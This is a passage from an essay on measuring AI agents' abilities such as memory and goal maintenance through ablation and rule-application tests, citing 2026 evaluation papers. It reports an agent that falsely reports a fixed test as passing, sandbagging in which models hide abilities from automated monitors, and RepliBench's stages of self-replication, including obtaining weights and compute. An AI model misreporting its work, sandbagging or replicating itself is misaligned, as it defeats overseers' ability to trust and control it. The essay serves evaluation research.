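Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) takes the ability-based approach, dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

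Planning and goal maintenance count as executive functions, while remembering to carry out a planned action at the right moment counts as memory. Shallice and Burgess's patients did not think of the next errand while they were busy, so their problem could be classed as either a memory problem or an executive one.

For each faculty, evaluators would give an AI system several tasks that target specific abilities. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should stay secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same tools. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

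So far this is a plan, and many of the tests do not exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation, and announces $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Good tests are therefore scarce for many of the abilities that frontal patients lose.

Burnell and colleagues do not want their profiles to replace activity-based tests. They call it "absolutely critical" to try a system on the work it will do. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work, a link that card sorting turned out to lack.

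### Self-replication in stages

RepliBench, a benchmark that AISI introduced in 2025, divides a dangerous activity into stages. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, to copy itself across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, install itself there and keep its access. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

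On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

Each of these stages draws on several components of agency. An agent that fails to keep its access may have planned badly, forgotten a password or stopped checking whether the machine was still running. RepliBench can therefore show which stage of self-replication an agent fails at, but not which ability it lacks.

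Scores on separate stages are also hard to combine. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing each of four stages. With one attempt at each, its chance of passing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. With three independent attempts at each, its chance of passing a given stage rises to about 94%, and its chance of passing all four to about 77%. Which figure is more accurate depends on whether a failed attempt alerts anyone, which testing one stage at a time does not measure. RepliBench's tasks are also simpler than the real ones, and AISI notes that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

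A later benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), gives agents five tasks that use ordinary command-line tools and combines the results into one self-replication score. A single score makes models easier to compare, but it can hide the stage at which a model fails.

### Changing one part of a real task

Unlike clinicians, AI evaluators can take an agent that performs a realistic activity, change one component, and run it again from the same starting point.

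*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes systematically measuring one ability at a time. To test memory, an evaluator might lengthen the gap between when a fact appears and when the agent needs it, or extend the session beyond the context window. To test planning, the evaluator might insert different kinds of errors into tool results and see whether the agent changes its approach. The evaluator can also remove tools one at a time.

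Upreti and colleagues illustrate the need to measure abilities separately with an agent that has to repair a failing software test. The agent fixes one fault, then brings it back by partly overwriting the fix while dealing with another. It then reports success without running the test again. Each step might look reasonable by itself, and a score for the whole task would record only a failure. Upreti and colleagues attribute the overwritten fix to memory, and the false report to planning and poor control of the sequence.

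That diagnosis is plausible, but one run can't confirm it, because an agent may overwrite a fix it remembers. No experiments have yet tested the proposal, including its central prediction that agents with equal overall scores will have different profiles and fail in different ways when people use them.

### An agent with and without its notes

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much an agent relies on its notes. The agent does a set of short tasks and a set of long ones, with its notes and without them. These are invented results:

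| Tasks | Success with notes | Success without notes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Long | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Removing the notes may do some general harm, for instance if the agent wastes time looking for a missing file. The 2-point drop on short tasks is an estimate of that harm. Subtracting it from the 40-point drop on long tasks leaves 38 points. This suggests that the agent relies on stored information mainly when a task is long, probably because a short task fits in its context window.

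Estimating the 38-point difference precisely takes many runs. With 20 runs for each of the four percentages, its 95% interval would be about 1 to 75 points. With 100 runs each, it would be about 21 to 55.

Even a precise figure would leave other explanations open. Odds give a fairer comparison than percentages when the starting scores differ. The odds of success fall only from 4 to about 3.5 on the short tasks, but from 1.5 to 0.25 on the long tasks, a sixfold drop. So the difference is not just a result of using percentages. It could still be a result of difficulty, because long tasks are usually harder as well as longer, and any disturbance may reduce performance more on hard tasks. To check, the evaluator could add short tasks that are hard and long tasks that are easy.

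A better check would be to remove something else, such as a calculator. If that lowered scores on short tasks full of arithmetic but not on the long tasks, the two results would form a double dissociation, and difficulty alone could not explain both.

A small harm at every step could also add up over a long task. Losing the notes cuts success to 97.5% of its former level on short tasks and to a third on long ones. If a long task had about 43 times as many steps as a short one, the same harm per step would produce both figures, since 0.975⁴³ is about a third. In that case, the notes might be helping the agent think clearly at each step, perhaps by making it reason more carefully, rather than helping it recall anything from long ago.

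Finally, notes can hold a plan, a checklist or a statement of the goal as well as facts. An agent that loses all of these may fail because it does not maintain its goal. The evaluator could delete only the facts in one set of runs and only the plan in another.

### Removing memories from real agents

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, ran a version of this experiment on a small model they had trained to keep notes in files. Its tasks included shopping, repairing software and searching for evidence. Partway through, its context was replaced, and only the files carried information across. Blanking the files at the first replacement lowered average success by 14.1 points, and swapping in notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. The agent therefore needed files with the right content.

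Suddenly removing an agent's notes might exaggerate their value, because the agent had learned to work with them. Luo and colleagues also trained a separate agent that could keep only one short handover file, so sudden removal cannot explain its lower score. It completed 41.8% of tasks on average, compared with 54.4% for the agent that could write any files.

*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) allows a similar comparison of two drops in robotics. When a robot's controlling agent had to decide for itself when to use its memory, success fell by 17.2 points on ten tasks that involved notes and by 3.0 points on six others, a difference of 14.2. Sorting tasks by whether they need notes is better than sorting them by length, because longer tasks also tend to be harder. The researchers also paired each run with a run of the complete system. In 123 of the 800 pairs, only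 the complete system succeeded, and in 28 only the changed system did, so the change did not always hurt.

An evaluator can also remove so much that the agent fails nearly every task, which reveals little about what each task requires. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that operated phone apps. Within three attempts, the agent succeeded on 45% of tasks with its long-term memory and 25% without it. Removing its short-term memory as well made it essentially unusable. H.M.'s results are informative because he kept enough working memory to understand the tests and attempt them.

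The most precise removals come from an experiment on play, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 13 copies of an agent, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned goal. Every hour they reset the island and cleared the agent's context but kept its notes. The agents stacked blocks, climbed hills, invented sports and wrote down the techniques they discovered.

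One technique was to throw a rock hard enough to create extra blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of it from one agent's notes, the agent built an average of two towers in an hour instead of six, while its scores on three other goals did not change. They also erased another agent's notes on throwing blocks while jumping. That agent then took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point, but it got more objects up there when it was allowed to carry them, apparently because it fell back on a slower and more reliable method.

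These edits can remove one technique from an agent's memory and later restore it, which no surgeon could do for a patient. But they show only which piece of knowledge a task needs, a narrower question than whether the agent has a working memory system. Cloos and colleagues also chose which three agents to edit, so the clean results may not be typical.

### A rule to apply later

An evaluator can separate forgetting from goal neglect by giving an agent a rule and later testing both its behavior and its memory. For example, a user might tell an agent at the start of a job that any payment above €500 needs approval from the finance team. Many steps later, an invoice for €620 arrives, and nobody mentions the rule. The evaluator records whether the agent seeks approval and then asks it to state the rule.

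| Applies the rule unprompted? | States it when asked? | Most likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent kept the rule and used it at the right time | It seeks approval for every payment |
| No | Yes | Goal neglect | It thought the rule did not cover this payment, or chose to ignore it |
| No | No | It lost the rule | It never understood the rule |
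| Yes | No | It acted from habit, or copied earlier payments in its record | It is cautious by default, or misread the question |

Asking about the rule could remind the agent of it, so the question has to come second. Evaluators can do better than Duncan could with his volunteers, because they can copy the agent when the invoice arrives. One copy continues the job and the other answers the question, both starting from the same state. The answer still does not prove that the rule was influencing the agent at that moment.

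The test also needs invoices below €500, because otherwise an agent that seeks approval for everything would get full marks. The agent needs to act at the right time, too. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to share some slides later. A conversation about revising the slides might remind the agent of the request, but it would be too early to share them then.

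*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in much this way. In one scenario, a user puts a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things for a while and then says they have arrived. A helpful assistant would mention the cello. In a second version of the conversation, the user asks where the cello is.

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. The model had the information but often did not act on it, which is the pattern in the second row of the table.

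However, the user had not asked for a reminder, so the model may have failed in some cases because it didn't see that one was needed. The researchers therefore added an explicit request for one. In scenarios like the one with the cello, GPT-4.1's success rose from 57% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it rose from 32% to 81%. The remaining failures are better evidence of goal neglect, because the model had received a clear request.

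The wording of the later message also mattered. When it repeated words from the original rule, unprompted success stayed at around 90% even in the longest conversations. Volle's patients likewise did better when something on the screen could prompt them.

GPT-5.2's results show why it is useful to include cases where the rule does not apply. At its highest reasoning setting, the model gave a needed reminder 98% of the time in the standard version. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly said nothing only 44% of the time. GPT-4o missed more reminders but raised fewer false alarms. Stronger models now exist, so the method is more useful than these scores.

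### Hidden help and hidden ability

No task depends on a single ability. The payment test requires an agent to understand the rule, read the invoice and compare two numbers, so evaluators should first check that it can do this when the rule and invoice appear together. Competing work can also lower the score. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a hard math problem after it received the original information and before it had to act. The model gave the needed reminder about 76% of the time after the problems that took the least reasoning, and about 40% of the time after those that took the most.

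The scaffold may supply the ability that the test is supposed to measure. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), one agent does a job while a second keeps notes on it and decides when to send a reminder. The reminders help when they bring back something the first agent saw earlier and has stopped using. The second agent works much like a pager, so testing the pair together would reveal little about the first agent's goal maintenance.

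Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because people use whole systems and developers often do not disclose how the parts work. But they acknowledge that if a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. When developers give evaluators access to the parts, it makes sense to test the complete system to find out what it can do, and a stripped-down version to find out why.

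A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI reports that models can sometimes tell testing from real use, and that some can hide an ability when instructed to, even from automated monitors. It had not detected any model doing this without instruction during its tests. Ability-based tests may be especially easy to recognise, because few real users ask an assistant to sort cards by an unstated rule. A model could also deliberately fail only the memory tests, which would look just like a dissociation.

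An evaluator who prepares a model poorly can miss an ability even when the model isn't being deceptive. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's instructions, tools and scaffold, and the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

The same problem can spoil an experiment that removes a component. Before Luo and colleagues trained their small model, it completed 17.4% of the tasks. With either of two ready-made memory systems added, it completed only 19.7% or 17.8%. Someone comparing these versions would have concluded that memory hardly mattered. After training with files, the model completed 54.4% of the tasks and depended heavily on what it had written. Much of the improvement came from practice at the tasks, since a model trained to summarise its context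 instead of using files reached 48.0%. But removing an agent's notes can show how much they help only if the agent already knows how to use them.

### When the missing ability is cheap to add

Adding goal maintenance to an agent can be very easy. The easier it is, the weaker a developer's argument that the agent is safe because it cannot keep to a goal long enough to do serious harm.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, asked three models to follow formatting rules, such as ending with a set phrase, while doing other work. The extra work reduced compliance by 2% to 21%. Compliance fell most for rules that applied at the end of an answer and only a little for rules about avoiding something, such as commas. Putting the rule under a heading in capitals and adding a one-line reminder brought compliance to between 90% and 100% in many settings.

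The reminder may have helped less than this suggests, because the prompts that contained it also left out the writing task that originally came with each rule, so the models had less to do. Even so, anyone can add a heading and a sentence to a prompt, so a model's failure to follow a rule without them would be a poor reason to consider the model harmless.

Evaluators can check how much protection a missing ability provides by supplying that ability themselves. Suppose an agent completes 5% of a set of long, dangerous exercises alone and 60% when someone reminds it of its goal every hour. The 5% describes the agent on its own, but anyone could use an alarm program to send the reminders and get closer to 60%. If the reminders raised success only to 8%, the agent would probably lack something else too, and the low score would be more reassuring.

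The help should start small, because stronger help may supply more than one ability. For example, a message that names the next step does some of the agent's planning. Manly's tones gave no information about the task, so they are a good model for the mildest help. An evaluator could begin with a prompt to think about the overall goal, then restate the goal, and name the next step only if neither works. The least help that produces a dangerous result indicates what the agent lacks and how easily someone could provide it.

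### Testing again after an upgrade

If a reassuring result depended on a missing component, evaluators should repeat the test whenever a developer adds that component. The addition could be a new memory system, or a scaffold that sends reminders, divides up tasks or lets an agent set its own alarms. The new tests should cover dangerous activities from start to finish, because the added ability may let the agent use others that had made little difference before.

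They should also include the payment test and others like it, since better memory does not guarantee better use of rules. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the whole conversation, it acted correctly 60% of the time. That fell to between 41% and 53% with three systems that searched for relevant memories instead, because the situation that called for action often shared no words with the information needed. A fourth system, which kept important facts permanently in view, reached 62%. An upgrade that helps an agent remember its customers could therefore make it more likely to neglect a safety rule.

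Testing a fresh copy is not enough once an agent can learn from experience. Cloos and colleagues' 13 agents began with identical notes but developed different abilities. Eight recorded reaching the island's highest point, while one never got onto a raised platform. Six discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the simulation's designers had not known. Another agent wrote down a false belief about how to stack blocks, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased that belief.

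Evaluators should therefore test several copies of an agent that have already been working for some time, and repeat the tests as the copies' notes grow. To measure what experience has added, they can compare each copy with one whose notes are blank, much as Asawa and colleagues did. If a future agent stores its memories in its weights, erasing its notes won't remove them, so evaluators will need to compare it with a copy saved before it started learning.
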